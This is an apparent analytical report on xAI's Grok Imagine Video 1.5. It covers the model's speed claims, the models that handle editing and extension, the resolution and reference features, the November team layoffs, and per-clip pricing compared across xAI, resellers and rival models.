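xAI gave one measurement. Fast makes a six-second clip at 720p in about 25 seconds, and the previous model took "40+ seconds". xAI described this as almost double the speed. Taken at exactly 40 seconds, the old time is only 1.6 times the new one, and it would have to be 50 seconds for the speed to double. The plus sign leaves room for that. At 48 seconds, for example, "almost double" would be a fair description, but xAI didn't publish the exact figure.

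The saving is worthwhile even at the lower end. Someone who makes twenty attempts in a row would wait a little over eight minutes instead of more than thirteen. Each clip still takes about four times as long to make as to watch.

xAI measured the speed itself and didn't describe the conditions, such as how busy the service was or how many clips it timed. It also didn't name the previous model. If that was the model behind Grok Imagine 1.0, xAI's "40+ seconds" is far below the 110-second average that Artificial Analysis measured for it. The two may have timed clips of different lengths, or the API may have been slower than the apps. Either way, xAI's number isn't a reliable basis for a developer's plans.

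The text beside the chart in xAI's post attributes the 25 seconds to Fast, not the standard Video 1.5 in the API. xAI gave no time for the standard model, so the announcement doesn't show how much faster Fast is. The chart compares "Previous model" with "Grok Imagine Video 1.5" and leaves out the word "Fast", so a developer who looked only at the chart would expect that speed from the API.

#### Whether Fast reached the API

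Hong suggested watching whether xAI would take Fast beyond the web and phone apps. There is no sign that it did. The June post gives developers one identifier, `grok-imagine-video-1.5`. xAI's documentation changes of 1 August concern the same model, and its November page for that model doesn't mention a Fast version. xAI could have used the same techniques later to speed up the standard model under the same identifier, but it hasn't announced that.

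#### Whether Fast looks as good

xAI didn't publish a comparison of Fast with the standard model, and nobody else appears to have done so. WinBuzzer's *xAI Releases Grok Imagine Video 1.5 for AI Video Creators* cites a high position on a leaderboard where people vote between clips. The entry is for Grok Imagine Video 1.5 and doesn't mention Fast, so those votes are a poor guide to what an app user gets.

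The comparison matters because faster generation often lowers quality. A company can make a video model faster by shrinking it or by training it to form a clip in fewer steps, but either can reduce detail or make movement less steady. It can also use more or better chips for each clip, which needn't affect the picture. xAI hasn't disclosed which of these it did, so Fast could be visibly worse than the standard model or practically identical to it.

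A simple, fair test could use fifty starting pictures. Both models would make a clip from each picture with the same prompt, length and resolution, and viewers would choose between the two clips without knowing which model made which. The main difficulty is that the apps may rewrite a user's prompt before the model receives it, in which case the test would partly compare the prompts.

### Projects, parallel agents and search

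xAI announced three additions to the Grok Imagine apps in the same post and promised them "over the next few days":

- Projects keep related work together in the left sidebar. Someone making a birthday film could separate its pictures and clips from everything else they had made.
- Multiple agents let a user run several prompts at once instead of waiting for each clip to finish.
- Search finds an earlier picture or video in the user's library, which previously meant scrolling.

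With the agent xAI described, the user still writes each prompt, but the clips are made at the same time. This is more modest than what "agent" often means, which is a program that plans a task and carries out the steps on its own. For people who try many versions, making clips in parallel could save more time than the faster model. Four clips made one after another with Fast would take about 100 seconds, but they would take about 25 if they all ran at once and xAI had enough spare computing capacity.

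Developers could already run several requests at once through the API, and they could build something similar to projects and search with folders and a database of finished clips. These three features mostly brought the apps closer to what the API already allowed, and did not change the clips themselves.

### What xAI claimed about sound and motion

Apart from speed, xAI's claims about quality have no numbers attached. xAI promised the following:

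- The model creates sound effects, background noise and dialogue in the same pass as the picture, and the sounds "land on the action".
- Speech is clearer and matches the speaker's lips better.
- Movement holds together for the length of the clip, with fewer warped shapes.
- Objects have more believable weight and momentum.

According to the single-pass claim, the model generates video and sound together. An alternative is to make a silent clip first and have a second model add sound, but the second model then has to infer from the picture when a glass hits the floor. A model that generates both together is more likely to time the crash correctly, although it can still get it wrong. WinBuzzer noted that a small team might be able to skip a separate round of sound editing.

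"Better physics" here means that movement looks right to viewers. xAI didn't claim that the model calculates forces. In a weak clip, a hand may gain a finger as it turns, or a heavy crate may slide as though it weighed nothing. xAI's wording about clip length matters because such faults tend to build up, and a clip that looks convincing for two seconds can look wrong by the tenth.

xAI supported these claims with a film. David Thompson, who posts as @heavypulp, made a trailer called *Odyssey* entirely with Grok Imagine 1.5, and xAI published a look behind the scenes. Hong reported that Thompson's project used the Fast version, while xAI's post only refers to "Grok Imagine 1.5". The trailer is evidence of what a skilled person can get out of the model. It is much weaker evidence of what a typical clip looks like, because a trailer consists of short shots that somebody picked, and xAI's post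 doesn't give the number of attempts behind them.

WinBuzzer's main reservation was the 720p resolution limit, which it considered the clearest obstacle to professional work because several competitors already offered 1080p. xAI raised the limit six weeks later.

### Safeguards and the earlier abuse

xAI mentioned no safeguards in its June post and didn't link to a model card. A model card, which some companies call a system card, is a report in which a developer describes how it tested a model for harmful uses and what protections it added. No such card for Grok Imagine appears to exist.

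xAI had skipped this step before. It released the language model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, and according to Fortune (2025) it said that it had run tests of its own but gave no details. Publishing a card is common practice among the leading AI companies, and it isn't confined to chatbots. In April 2026, two months before Video 1.5 became generally available, OpenAI published OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) for a model that makes still pictures.

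A model card doesn't prevent abuse, but the card firm would have learned from one whether xAI had tested Video 1.5 with photographs of real people, what the model refuses to do with them and how often the refusals fail. Without one, the firm has to test the model itself.

Some protections exist besides the moderation system that blocks certain requests. *Grok Imagine Video 1.5*, a page from Opper, which resells access to AI models, lists abuse monitoring in xAI's data-handling terms but doesn't explain what xAI monitors for.

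xAI was more cautious with voices when it added them in the summer. Developers could choose from preset voices but couldn't upload recordings of their own, and the feature was at first open only to "trusted partners" in the United States, according to Tech Dev Notes. xAI's documentation doesn't give a reason, but the rule makes it harder to put words in a real person's mouth using that person's own voice. The company had no equivalent rule for pictures. Customers could upload their own, and keeping a face the same from one scene to the next was one of the uses that xAI advertised.

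#### How the coverage connected the two

By June, press coverage of Grok Imagine paid less attention to the recent scandal over sexualized images of real people made with Grok. eWeek's *xAI Launches Grok Imagine 1.0 Video Generator Amid Ongoing Safety Controversies* (2026) had referred to the subject in its headline when xAI released version 1.0 in February. WinBuzzer's June report mentioned the earlier controversy over nude deepfakes in one sentence of background, and Hong and The Tech Outlook didn't mention it in their reports on the release.

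WinBuzzer didn't report that anyone had misused Video 1.5 or that xAI had changed the model because of the scandal. The release and the scandal involve the same company and product line, but it would be wrong to present the June release as a cause of the abuse or a response to it.

Safeguards are still worth asking about for this model in particular, because at launch Video 1.5 could only work from a picture the user supplied. The card firm can use this feature to animate a customer's photograph of a grandmother, but someone else could use it to animate a photograph of a former partner. Text-to-video is less useful for that purpose, because a written description rarely produces a recognizable private individual.

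The card firm accepts photographs from strangers and can't tell whether the people in them have agreed. It could require customers to confirm that they have permission, keep a record of who ordered each clip, and have an employee review doubtful requests. xAI's moderation might catch the worst cases, but the firm would be unwise to rely on a system whose rules it doesn't know.

### Limits, regions and reliability after June

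General availability didn't immediately give developers more capacity. The limit of 60 requests a minute carried over from the preview, and xAI raised it at some point in the following five months. The two sets of conditions compare as follows:

| | Preview, June | Finished model, late November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request limit | 60 a minute | 10 a second |
| Regions | `us-east-1`, `us-west-2`, `eu-west-1` | `us-east-1`, `us-west-2` |

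Ten requests a second is 600 a minute, ten times the earlier limit. If the card firm had 300 orders waiting on the morning of Valentine's Day, submitting them all would take five minutes under the preview's limit and 30 seconds under the later one. Each clip would still take a minute or more to generate, so the higher limit matters most to businesses much larger than this one.

The European region that The Context found in June was no longer on xAI's list by November. Distance to the server hardly matters for video, because it adds only a fraction of a second and a clip takes much longer to generate. But location may matter to a European company that has promised its customers to keep their photographs in Europe. Such a company should ask xAI where it processes the photographs, because a list of regions in a developer guide isn't a contractual promise.

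Reliability is harder to judge. At some point after xAI added 1080p, Opper gave the service's availability as 99.03% over thirty days, which means about seven hours of trouble. Opper took the figure from xAI's official status reports, so it would miss any failure that the company didn't report, and a single month may not be typical.

To handle failures at xAI, Opper suggests naming a second model in the same request for the gateway to try if the first one fails. This would work reasonably well for a single greeting card but badly for the third shot of a birthday scene, because another company's model would probably make the child's face and the light look different from the first two shots.

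### The November layoffs

Less than five months after general availability, the company dismissed most of the people who worked on Grok Imagine. The Information, citing people familiar with the situation, reported in November that about 60 of them had lost their jobs within a week.

界面's *SpaceX AI据悉在Grok Imagine视频团队裁员60人* (2026) and 钛媒体's *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品* summarized the report of layoffs on the Grok Imagine video team on 13 November. According to both, a few employees stayed to keep the product running and users could still access it, but its future was uncertain without a dedicated team. The company was now prioritizing its AI coding tools and Grok Bot, an agent that carries out tasks for its user. Both articles repeat claims from the same unnamed sources, so they don't independently confirm the layoffs.

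The developer service stayed open after the layoffs. In late November, xAI's page for Video 1.5 still listed prices, limits and regions, and gave no closing date. This suggests more directly than the press reports do that the company meant to keep selling the model, at least for the time being.

The change of direction was still sharp. In February, Musk had reorganized xAI into four divisions, including Imagine under co-founder Guodong Zhang, according to The Deep Dive's *xAI Confirms Layoffs During Reorganization as Half of Founding Team Departs*. In March, when OpenAI gave up Sora, Musk promised to double down on video, as Bloomberg Law reported, but eight months later most of the team was gone.

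There had been a hint in October, when Musk announced that Grok Bot would use models from other companies, including the image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno. The stated aim was to use "whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome" (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). Midjourney competes directly with Grok Imagine's still-image generator. A company willing to use a competitor's images in its favoured product has less need for a large team of its own, although nobody has reported that this caused the layoffs.

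For a customer such as the card firm, the immediate risk is probably a gradual decline in the service. A small team can keep a finished model running for a long time, since it doesn't need further training to keep making the same kind of clip. New features, fixes for unusual faults and answers to difficult support questions are more likely to suffer. Competitors will also keep improving. The firm could protect itself by saving its starting pictures and prompts for reuse with another company's model, and by testing a replacement before it needs one.

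Between 14 November and 2 December, Releasebot collected fourteen updates to Grok Build, the company's coding tool, and the retirement notice for the old coding model from the company's public release notes, but nothing about Grok Imagine. This fits the reported priorities, but the period is short. Even when the team was at full strength, about six weeks passed between Video 1.5's general release and its next big update.

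## Generating, editing and extending: which model could do what

At launch, Video 1.5 could only animate a still picture. Over the next five months xAI added other ways to start a clip, but in November 2026 developers still needed the older `grok-imagine-video` to edit or extend a finished video.

### What each operation does

The contents of a request determine which operation runs in most cases. A written description alone produces text-to-video. Adding a picture in the `image` field animates that picture, while pictures in the `reference_images` field guide the clip but need not be its first frame. Editing and extension start from a finished video, and each has its own API endpoint.

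The older model could do all five. In May 2026, xAI gave these limits for it:

- It could generate up to 15 seconds of video.
- It could edit a video of up to 8.7 seconds.
- It could add 2 to 10 seconds to a video that was already 2 to 15 seconds long.

The resolution was 480p or 720p.

#### Starting from text or pictures

In text-to-video, the developer chooses the aspect ratio. TestingCatalog listed seven options when the service opened, including widescreen 16:9 and vertical 9:16. In image-to-video, the starting picture determines the aspect ratio.

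Reference-to-video is useful when the right starting picture doesn't exist. Suppose a customer of the greeting-card firm sends a photograph of a dog and another of a favourite beach. The firm would have to make a picture of the dog on the beach before using image-to-video, but with reference-to-video it can send both photographs and describe the scene. In xAI's sample from May, the prompt refers to the input pictures by number, and a person from the first walks down a fashion runway in the shirt from the second.

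Using reference pictures makes the opening frame less predictable. The older model also had tighter limits for this mode. progrok, a command-line tool for Grok's video models, accepts up to seven reference pictures and a clip of up to ten seconds, and doesn't let the user add a starting image to the same request.

#### Editing

To edit a video, the developer sends it with an instruction such as "Give the woman a silver necklace". The new clip has the same length, aspect ratio and resolution as the original. Resolution is capped at 720p, so a 1080p original comes back at 720p. Developers can't choose these settings, according to xAI's *Video Editing*.

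xAI advises developers to spell out what should stay the same. Its own example asks for a red dress and then lists the woman's face, hands, pose and background as things to leave alone. This suggests that unwanted changes are a real risk. If the card firm recolours a grandmother's scarf, someone should check that the face is still hers.

The 8.7-second limit is awkward because the same model can generate 15-second clips. The firm would have to trim a ten-second clip or edit it in two pieces, and the scarf might come out a slightly different red in each. xAI doesn't explain the figure. Scenario's *xAI*, a reference page from a company that resells access to the models, says that Scenario automatically reduces videos to 8.7 seconds and 720p before editing. This is convenient, but a customer could unexpectedly lose the end of a longer clip.

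Developers can send several edits of one video at the same time. In xAI's example, three separate requests give the woman in a video a necklace, a red outfit and a black hat. Each request starts from the original, so the developer gets three versions with one change each. To get all three changes in one video, the developer would have to put them in one instruction or feed each result into the next edit.

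#### Extension

Extension takes a finished video and a description of what happens next, and returns a single file with the original followed by the new part. The `duration` setting covers only the new part, which is six seconds by default. Extending a ten-second video by five seconds produces a 15-second video, as xAI's *Video Extension* explains.

The longest possible result is therefore 25 seconds, which is too long to extend again. To reach 35 seconds, a developer could copy the last 15 seconds into a new clip, extend it by ten seconds and attach the new footage to the end of the 25-second video. The picture may get worse with each round, as it does when developers chain clips by hand.

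xAI describes extension as continuing from the last frame. It doesn't explain whether the model also receives the movement and sound that came before. This matters for a shot of someone talking, because one frame can't show what the person sounds like or how fast the camera was moving.

Editing and extension are easy to mix up in code. In Vercel's version of the API, a developer who supplies only a video and a prompt gets an edit. To extend the video, the developer must also set the mode to `extend-video`, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Video Extension*. Without that setting, a request for a cat to leap off a windowsill would add the leap to the existing clip without making it longer.

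### Could Video 1.5 edit and extend at launch?

Cloudflare wrote that the preview model "Generates, edits, and extends videos", and its schema offered a choice of `generate`, `edit` or `extend`. Ishtiaq also included video extension in a guide to the model dated 2 June, the day before xAI announced the preview.

The evidence strongly suggests that Grok Imagine Video 1.5 could not edit or extend videos. xAI described the preview as an image-to-video model that "turns a single still image into fluid, cinematic video". At general availability, xAI again told developers to supply a starting image and describe the motion. Neither post mentions editing or extending a video. That alone proves little, since short announcements leave things out, but other companies' instructions from the time are consistent with this conclusion.

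Runware required exactly one image for the preview, accepted it only as the first frame, and had no field for a source video. progrok's developer tested the preview with live requests and listed it as image-to-video only. progrok's sample commands for editing and extension didn't name a model, so they used the default, the older `grok-imagine-video`.

ToolWorthy's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026), a buyer's guide from about five days after general availability, tells developers who need text-to-video, editing or extension to use the older model. It cites xAI's documentation to show that version 1.5 lacks text-to-video. TanStack's *Video Generation*, which documents a code library, likewise labels the older model "text-to-video + image-to-video" and version 1.5 "image-to-video only".

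Vercel's *AI Gateway Video Editing*, last updated on 8 September, has the clearest statement: "Only `spacexai/grok-imagine-video` supports video editing. The 1.5 models do not." Vercel's extension guide has the same rule for extension. By then xAI had been adding features to Video 1.5 for weeks, so it seems unlikely that the company launched the model with editing and extension and then removed both without anyone reporting it.

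The published tests from June don't record anyone trying to edit or extend a video with the preview, though a failed request would have settled whether it could do so.

Even so, xAI's account is much more likely to be right. Cloudflare probably carried its description over from the older model, which could do all three. Ishtiaq may have made a similar mistake, or may have been describing what people could do in the Grok apps, where users may not know which model handles each step.

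A developer who relied on what Cloudflare said could have lost some time. As of November, xAI returns a `failed_precondition` error when the chosen model doesn't support an operation, explicitly including editing and extension. Resending the same request won't help, so the developer has to switch models.

### From 720p to 1080p

xAI raised the resolution limit sooner than its announcements suggest. About five days after general availability, ToolWorthy still gave 480p and 720p as the only choices. On 24 June xAI added 1080p to its developer documentation, with a note that it worked only on `grok-imagine-video-1.5` and only for image-to-video, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs release notes (2026-06-24)* (2026).

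The option seems to have been in use before the end of July. In a July copy of its page for the finished model, Vercel offered 480p, 720p and 1080p at rates that depended on the resolution. It still described the model as image-to-video.

On 31 July, xAI announced in *Imagine Video 1.5 with References* (2026) that "Native 1080p is now supported with text-to-video and image-to-video". Developers had already been able to request 1080p clips for five weeks, so it may not have been clear to them what was new.

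"Native" means that the model generates the picture at full size. With upscaling, the model makes a smaller video and a second process enlarges it. A 1080p frame has 2.25 times as many pixels as a 720p frame, so an upscaler has to estimate more than half of the final picture. This can work well for a wall or a cloudy sky, but if the name on a birthday cake is a blur at 720p, the upscaler can't reliably recover the letters.

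Two of the July changes are clear. Text-to-video now worked at 1080p, which the June note had ruled out. 1080p also became generally available on grok.com/imagine and in the phone apps, whereas the June change had applied only to the API.

It is less clear whether image-to-video clips in the API got better, because xAI never described how the June 1080p option worked. xAI could have upscaled the clips in June and switched to native generation in July, which would explain the word "now". But an upscaler can enlarge almost any finished video, so if xAI had been using one in June, it could have offered 1080p for the older model too. It didn't, which is weak evidence that the 1080p was native from the start. Anyone who kept a 1080p clip from June could make another from the same picture and compare the fine detail.

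The distinction mattered more in practice once xAI released a cheaper model, `grok-imagine-video-1.5-lite`. In November, xAI listed 1080p for both models but said that Lite produces it by upscaling 720p. The card firm might not notice the difference in a card that people open on their phones, but would be more likely to notice it on a television or in a scene with small writing.

### How text-to-video works

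On 31 July, xAI also let developers use Video 1.5 without a starting image. The post briefly said that text-to-video "pairs our image generation with image-to-video". On 6 August, Tech Dev Notes recorded a fuller explanation in the documentation, and it still applied in November to both Video 1.5 and Lite. A request goes through two steps:

1. An image model draws a still picture from the written description.
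2. The video model animates that picture.

The developer sends one request and gets back only the finished video. Vercel's white-rabbit sample from June used two requests to do much the same thing, and xAI has since automated that process.

The disclosure helps explain the sequence of releases. xAI could add text-to-video by putting an image generator in front of a model that already animated pictures, without necessarily retraining the video model. xAI hasn't said whether it also changed it. Its explanation covers only the 1.5 models, so the older model may work differently.

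The main consequence for the developer is less control than the two steps could offer. The first picture fixes the faces, clothes, lighting and layout, but nobody can look at it before the video model starts work. If the image model draws a birthday cake with the wrong number of candles, the video model will most likely animate that mistake, and the developer will find out minutes later, after paying for the clip.

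The card firm could avoid this by doing the steps itself. xAI's *Image & Video Overview* says that in November the company's image API could generate up to ten pictures per request. The firm could request ten versions of the cake, pick one with the right candles and send it to Video 1.5 as a starting image. It could also write separate prompts for the picture and the movement, whereas a single text-to-video request needs one prompt to cover both.

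The difference matters most when something is meant to appear partway through. If a prompt describes a delivery driver walking up to an empty porch with flowers, the image model has to depict a single moment, and it may well draw the driver already there. If the firm sends a picture of the empty porch instead, it can be sure that the clip starts with no one in it.

A developer can recover something close to the hidden picture by saving the first frame of the video. If the scene looks right but the movement doesn't, that frame can serve as the starting image for another attempt. The frame won't be as sharp as the original still, especially if the clip was 480p.

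A single text-to-video request is still the better choice in some cases. A website that makes a quick clip from whatever a visitor types has nobody to choose among ten pictures. Text-to-video also lets the developer set the aspect ratio, which image-to-video ignores. But a developer who already makes a good starting picture gains little from the July feature.

### References, voices and pinned frames

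The July update gave Video 1.5 its own version of reference-to-video, which accepted up to seven pictures. xAI recommended using each picture to specify one element, such as a face, a product or a location. A user could then change either the person or the studio in a podcast video and keep the other the same.

Reference-to-video was new for Video 1.5. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs release notes* (2026) recorded on 1 August that the documentation no longer described the feature as unsupported on the model. It also recorded a 720p limit for clips made from references, so the new 1080p option didn't apply to them. By November, Video 1.5 could make a 15-second clip from references, while the older model was still limited to ten seconds.

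#### Voices

xAI's rules on voices changed within a week. On 6 August, xAI opened the preset voices, up to three in a clip, to all developers and let trusted partners ask to use their own audio files.

The original ban on uploaded recordings was brief, but xAI still controlled who could use them. The card firm could give a cartoon grandmother the same preset voice in every scene without special permission, but it would need xAI's approval to use the real grandmother's voice.

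By November, developers could also turn off the sound by setting `generate_audio` to false in a request. This suits the firm's 30-second birthday scene, where it wants one piece of music across all three shots and would otherwise have to remove the generated sound from each.

#### Pictures at exact moments

By mid-November, xAI had doubled the limit on reference pictures to 14 and let developers pin pictures to particular moments in a clip. Unlike a reference, a pinned picture has to appear as a frame in the clip. In June, Runware had accepted only a first frame. Now a developer could also set the last frame and up to four in between, for up to six pinned pictures in all.

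xAI places the frames in between at intervals of a third of a second. In a ten-second clip this gives 29 possible positions. The firm could start its birthday scene with the child at the garden gate, pin a picture of the candles at six seconds and end on the whole family. The model would then have to create the movement that connects them. If two pinned pictures are close together but very different, it has little time to get from one to the other, so the change may look abrupt.

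Developers can combine pinned frames with references and preset voices. This wasn't yet possible in August, when invideo's *Grok Imagine AI Generator* warned readers that they could animate a still or use character references, but not both in one request. The older model still had this restriction in November.

xAI treats a starting image combined with a pinned last frame, or with any frames in between, as reference-to-video, which is limited to 720p. If xAI applies this rule as written, the card firm has to choose between 1080p and control over how the clip ends.

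Resellers may not offer all of this. On 5 November, Scenario still accepted at most seven reference pictures, and part of its description mentioned only three. Its settings for Video 1.5 had no option to pin the last frame. xAI may have introduced the higher limit in the days after that, or Scenario may not have updated its own. A developer who needs 14 pictures should check the reseller's limit as well as xAI's.

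### Where editing and extension stand now

xAI still assigns both jobs to the older model. Its documentation of 13 November names `grok-imagine-video` for editing and for extension, and its table of editing limits gives no other choice. The limits are the ones from May.

The examples in xAI's extension guide probably use Video 1.5 only to make the clip that is then extended. On 1 August, Tech Dev Notes recorded that xAI had changed the examples to use Video 1.5, which could suggest that the newer model had gained the ability to extend videos. In the October version of the sample program, Video 1.5 makes a five-second clip of a cat on a windowsill. The program then sends the clip to `grok-imagine-video`, which adds six seconds in which the cat notices a butterfly and leaps.

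This works, but the second half of the clip comes from the older model, which xAI considers worse at movement and speech. Viewers may notice the change, particularly if someone is talking. The older model also limits the whole result to 720p, so extending a 1080p clip lowers the resolution of the original footage.

Editing has the same problem and a shorter time limit. If the card firm made a 15-second clip at 1080p and the customer then asked for a blue scarf, the firm would have to cut the clip to 8.7 seconds or split it, and the edited video would have fewer than half as many pixels per frame.

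The firm can work around both limits in Video 1.5. To continue a clip at 1080p, it can save the clip's last frame, animate that, and join the two files. To change the scarf, the firm can edit the original still and animate that again. The new video will be sharp and show the right scarf, but the grandmother won't move exactly as she did before. If the customer liked the way she laughed, the older model's edit may be better despite its lower resolution.

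Other companies' models have looser limits. According to Vercel, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 can generate up to 30 seconds of video and edit or extend videos of 2 to 30 seconds, with extensions at up to 1080p. For a business that mainly changes existing footage, this difference from xAI's service matters more than the number of reference pictures. The business would still need to try both models to see which makes better edits.

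xAI hasn't explained why Video 1.5 can't edit. Editing requires a model to take in a whole video and preserve most of it, which is a different task from continuing a single picture. The November layoffs make it less likely that the company will add the feature soon. Customers also have a reason to watch for any plan to retire `grok-imagine-video`. If that happened before another model could replace it, they would lose xAI's editing and extension altogether.

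The table gives the limits in xAI's API at the end of June, after the first 1080p change, and in mid-November. "Older" means `grok-imagine-video`, which could also animate still pictures at up to 720p throughout this period.

| Operation | Date in 2026 | Model | Length | Aspect ratio | Maximum resolution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text-to-video | June | Older | 1–15 s | Seven choices | 720p |
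| Text-to-video | November | Video 1.5 | 1–15 s | Nine choices, with 21:9 and 5:2 added | 1080p |
| Image-to-video | June | Video 1.5 | 1–15 s | Same as the picture | 1080p |
| Image-to-video | November | Video 1.5 | 1–15 s | Same as the picture | 1080p |
| Reference-to-video | June | Older | Up to 10 s | Set by the developer | 720p |
| Reference-to-video | November | Video 1.5 | 1–15 s | Set by the developer | 720p |
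| Editing | June and November | Older | Source of up to 8.7 s | Same as the source | 720p |
| Extension | June and November | Older | Source of 2–15 s, plus 2–10 s | Same as the source | 720p |

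## What a clip cost

A ten-second clip made from one picture cost $1.41 at 720p when xAI released Video 1.5, and it still cost $1.41 in late November. xAI charges for each second of finished video at a rate that depends on the resolution, then adds one cent for each picture the customer supplies. xAI lists these rates on its page for the model:

| Resolution | Rate per second | Ten-second clip from one picture |
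| --- | --- | --- |
| 480p | $0.08 | $0.81 |
| 720p | $0.14 | $1.41 |
| 1080p, added after launch | $0.25 | $2.51 |

The formula is:

cost = seconds × rate + pictures × $0.01

A 10-second 720p clip with one input picture costs 10 × $0.14 + 1 × $0.01 = $1.41. Even 14 reference pictures add only $0.14, the price of one more second at 720p. Preset voices are free, and xAI lists no separate charge for sound, so turning the sound off apparently saves nothing.

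Higher resolutions cost more per second but less per pixel. A 1080p frame has about five times as many pixels as a 480p frame, but a second of 1080p video costs about three times as much.

Text-to-video has no picture charge because the customer doesn't supply a picture. Fal, which resells the model at xAI's rates, confirms this in *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Text to Video*. A developer saves a cent by letting xAI draw the hidden first frame, but this usually ends up costing more. In November, xAI listed its image model at $0.04 per picture, so the greeting-card firm could choose from ten stills for $0.40, while one ten-second clip with a mistake in the first frame would cost it $1.40.

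### The $4.20 error

When Video 1.5 became generally available, at least one report gave its price as $4.20 a minute at 720p. The correct figure is twice that:

- Video 1.5: 60 × $0.14 = $8.40 a minute
- The older `grok-imagine-video`: 60 × $0.07 = $4.20 a minute

StreamingMeme's *xAI launches Grok Video 1.5 at 86% lower price than Sora* (2026), a summary of a TechTimes report, gives the wrong figure. A few lines later, it gives the correct rate of $0.14 a second, which readers could have used to catch the mistake.

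A writer probably took the $4.20 figure from coverage of the older model without checking whether the new one cost the same. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* had correctly given that price for Grok Imagine 1.0 months earlier. Someone could also have got $4.20 by calculating the price of 30 seconds instead of 60, but that is less likely.

The 86% in the headline supports this explanation. A price of $4.20 is 86% below $30, so the comparison was based on a Sora price of $30 a minute, or $0.50 a second. The earlier article also described a seven-fold price gap, which is equivalent. With the correct price of $8.40, the saving against $30 falls to 72%.

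Even 72% probably overstates the saving for clips of the same resolution. RCTV's *AI Video Weekly Roundup* (2026) put Sora 2 Pro at $0.30 a second at 720p, or $18 a minute. Video 1.5 was about 53% cheaper than that, which is still a large saving but far smaller than the one in the headline.

RCTV made a different mistake about xAI's own price, reporting a flat $0.08 a second "regardless of resolution", or $4.80 a minute. That rate is right for 480p but much too low for 720p. The Context had reported both rates on 10 June, almost two weeks earlier.

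xAI made this second mistake easy. At the top of the model's page it shows a single output price of $0.08 per second, and the rates for each resolution are further down. In July it added price tables to its documentation, but they also gave just one rate per model, $0.080 for Video 1.5 and $0.050 for the older one, as Tech Dev Notes recorded. By November, xAI's overview had the more helpful wording "From $0.08 / sec".

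Either error could make a budget badly wrong. Suppose the card firm expected to make 600 ten-second clips a month at 720p, or 100 minutes of video. At $4.20 a minute, it would budget $420, but the bill would be $840, plus $6 for the pictures.

### The older model and Video 1.5 Lite

Version 1.5 cost xAI's existing customers more than the older model. According to xAI's page for the older model in June, it cost $0.05 a second at 480p and $0.07 at 720p, plus $0.002 per picture. A ten-second 720p clip from one picture therefore cost about $0.70, half the price of the same clip from Video 1.5. At 480p, Video 1.5 cost 60% more per second.

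Developers still need the older model for editing. xAI charges for both the input video, at $0.01 a second, and the output, at $0.07 a second for 720p. Recolouring a scarf in a clip of the maximum length, 8.7 seconds, therefore costs about $0.70, which is less than making the clip again with Video 1.5. In June, xAI described its price for extending videos as a promotional rate that could change.

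The much cheaper Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Lite makes clips of up to 15 seconds, with speech, from text or a picture. Its price starts at $0.02 a second, or $0.20 for a ten-second clip. If Lite has the same one-cent picture charge as the standard model, a ten-second clip from one picture costs $0.21, about a quarter of the standard model's price at 480p.

#### When Lite came out

Lite most likely came out around 1 October 2026. Vercel's *xAI models*, a price list for the models on its gateway, has an entry with that date at $0.02 a second and $0.01 per picture. The entry has no name, but its price matches Lite's and differs from those of the other two video models on the list.

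The exact day is less certain. Vercel dates the finished Video 1.5 to 22 June, six days after xAI released it, so Vercel's date for Lite could be off by a similar amount. SpaceXSI's release log still had no entry for Lite on 13 November, although the company's overview from that day marks the model as new.

#### What Lite costs at each resolution

Only Lite's lowest rate, $0.02, is clear. xAI's overview lists 480p, 720p and 1080p but gives only the starting price. Vercel's entry has "+2 more" beside the $0.02, which suggests three rates, one for each resolution. If so, $0.02 is almost certainly the 480p rate.

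Guessing Lite's 720p and 1080p prices from the standard model's would be risky. If they rose with resolution in the same proportion, 720p would cost $0.035 a second and 1080p about $0.063. But Lite makes its 1080p clips by enlarging 720p ones, which should take less computing than generating them at full size, so xAI could reasonably charge a smaller premium for 1080p. A developer can find the actual prices for a few cents by running a one-second test at each resolution and reading the cost in xAI's responses.

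### What different sellers charged

Most developers could buy the finished model through Vercel, which charges the same rates as xAI, as it did for the preview. Vercel also gives users who haven't yet paid for anything $5 of credit every 30 days. That would cover three ten-second clips at 720p if the credit applies to video, which a developer should check first.

Fal matches xAI at 480p and 720p, including the one-cent charge for a picture, and includes sound in the price.

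Cloudflare's price is harder to compare because its public page for the preview, *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Preview*, doesn't list it and sends customers to their Cloudflare dashboard. Cloudflare's 5% fee on credit raises the cost of the $1.41 clip to about $1.48.

Pika, a video company that also resells other companies' models, charges $0.084 a second at 480p, $0.147 at 720p and $0.0105 per picture, all exactly 5% above xAI's prices. The card firm would pay the same total through Pika or Cloudflare, but Cloudflare charges its fee when the firm buys credit, so the fee won't appear in the cost of an individual clip.

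Other resellers charged more. EmpirioLabs' *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 API* lists rates 20% above xAI's at all three resolutions and a picture charge of $0.05, five times xAI's. AI/ML API listed the preview at $0.104 a second, 30% above xAI's 480p rate, without giving a resolution. That price probably applied only to 480p, because it was lower than xAI's 720p rate.

This is what one ten-second 720p clip from one picture costs through each seller whose 720p rate is known:

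| Seller | Clip price | Extra cost compared with xAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | $1.41 | None |
| Vercel | $1.41 | None |
| Fal | $1.41 | None |
| Cloudflare | $1.48, including the fee on credit | 5% |
| Pika | $1.48 | 5% |
| EmpirioLabs | $1.73 | 23% |

Default settings can matter more than the markup. A developer who doesn't specify length or resolution gets eight seconds at 480p from xAI, which costs $0.65 with one input picture. EmpirioLabs defaults to ten seconds at 720p and charges $1.73 for the same request. The developer might not have wanted to pay for the extra length and resolution.

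A 5% markup adds about seven cents to a $1.41 clip, which can be worth paying for the convenience of a single bill. At 600 clips a month, the markup comes to about $42, which may be less than the cost of bookkeeping for a separate account. At 60,000 clips, it comes to more than $4,000, and a direct account with xAI becomes more attractive.

### How the price compared with rivals

In June, reports could fairly call Video 1.5 cheap compared with the best-known models. RCTV listed Sora 2 Pro at $0.30 a second, or $3.00 for a ten-second 720p clip. The same length and resolution cost $1.40 from xAI, before the picture charge. StreamingMeme listed the higher-quality version of Google's Veo at $24 a minute, or $4.00 for ten seconds, but did not give the resolution.

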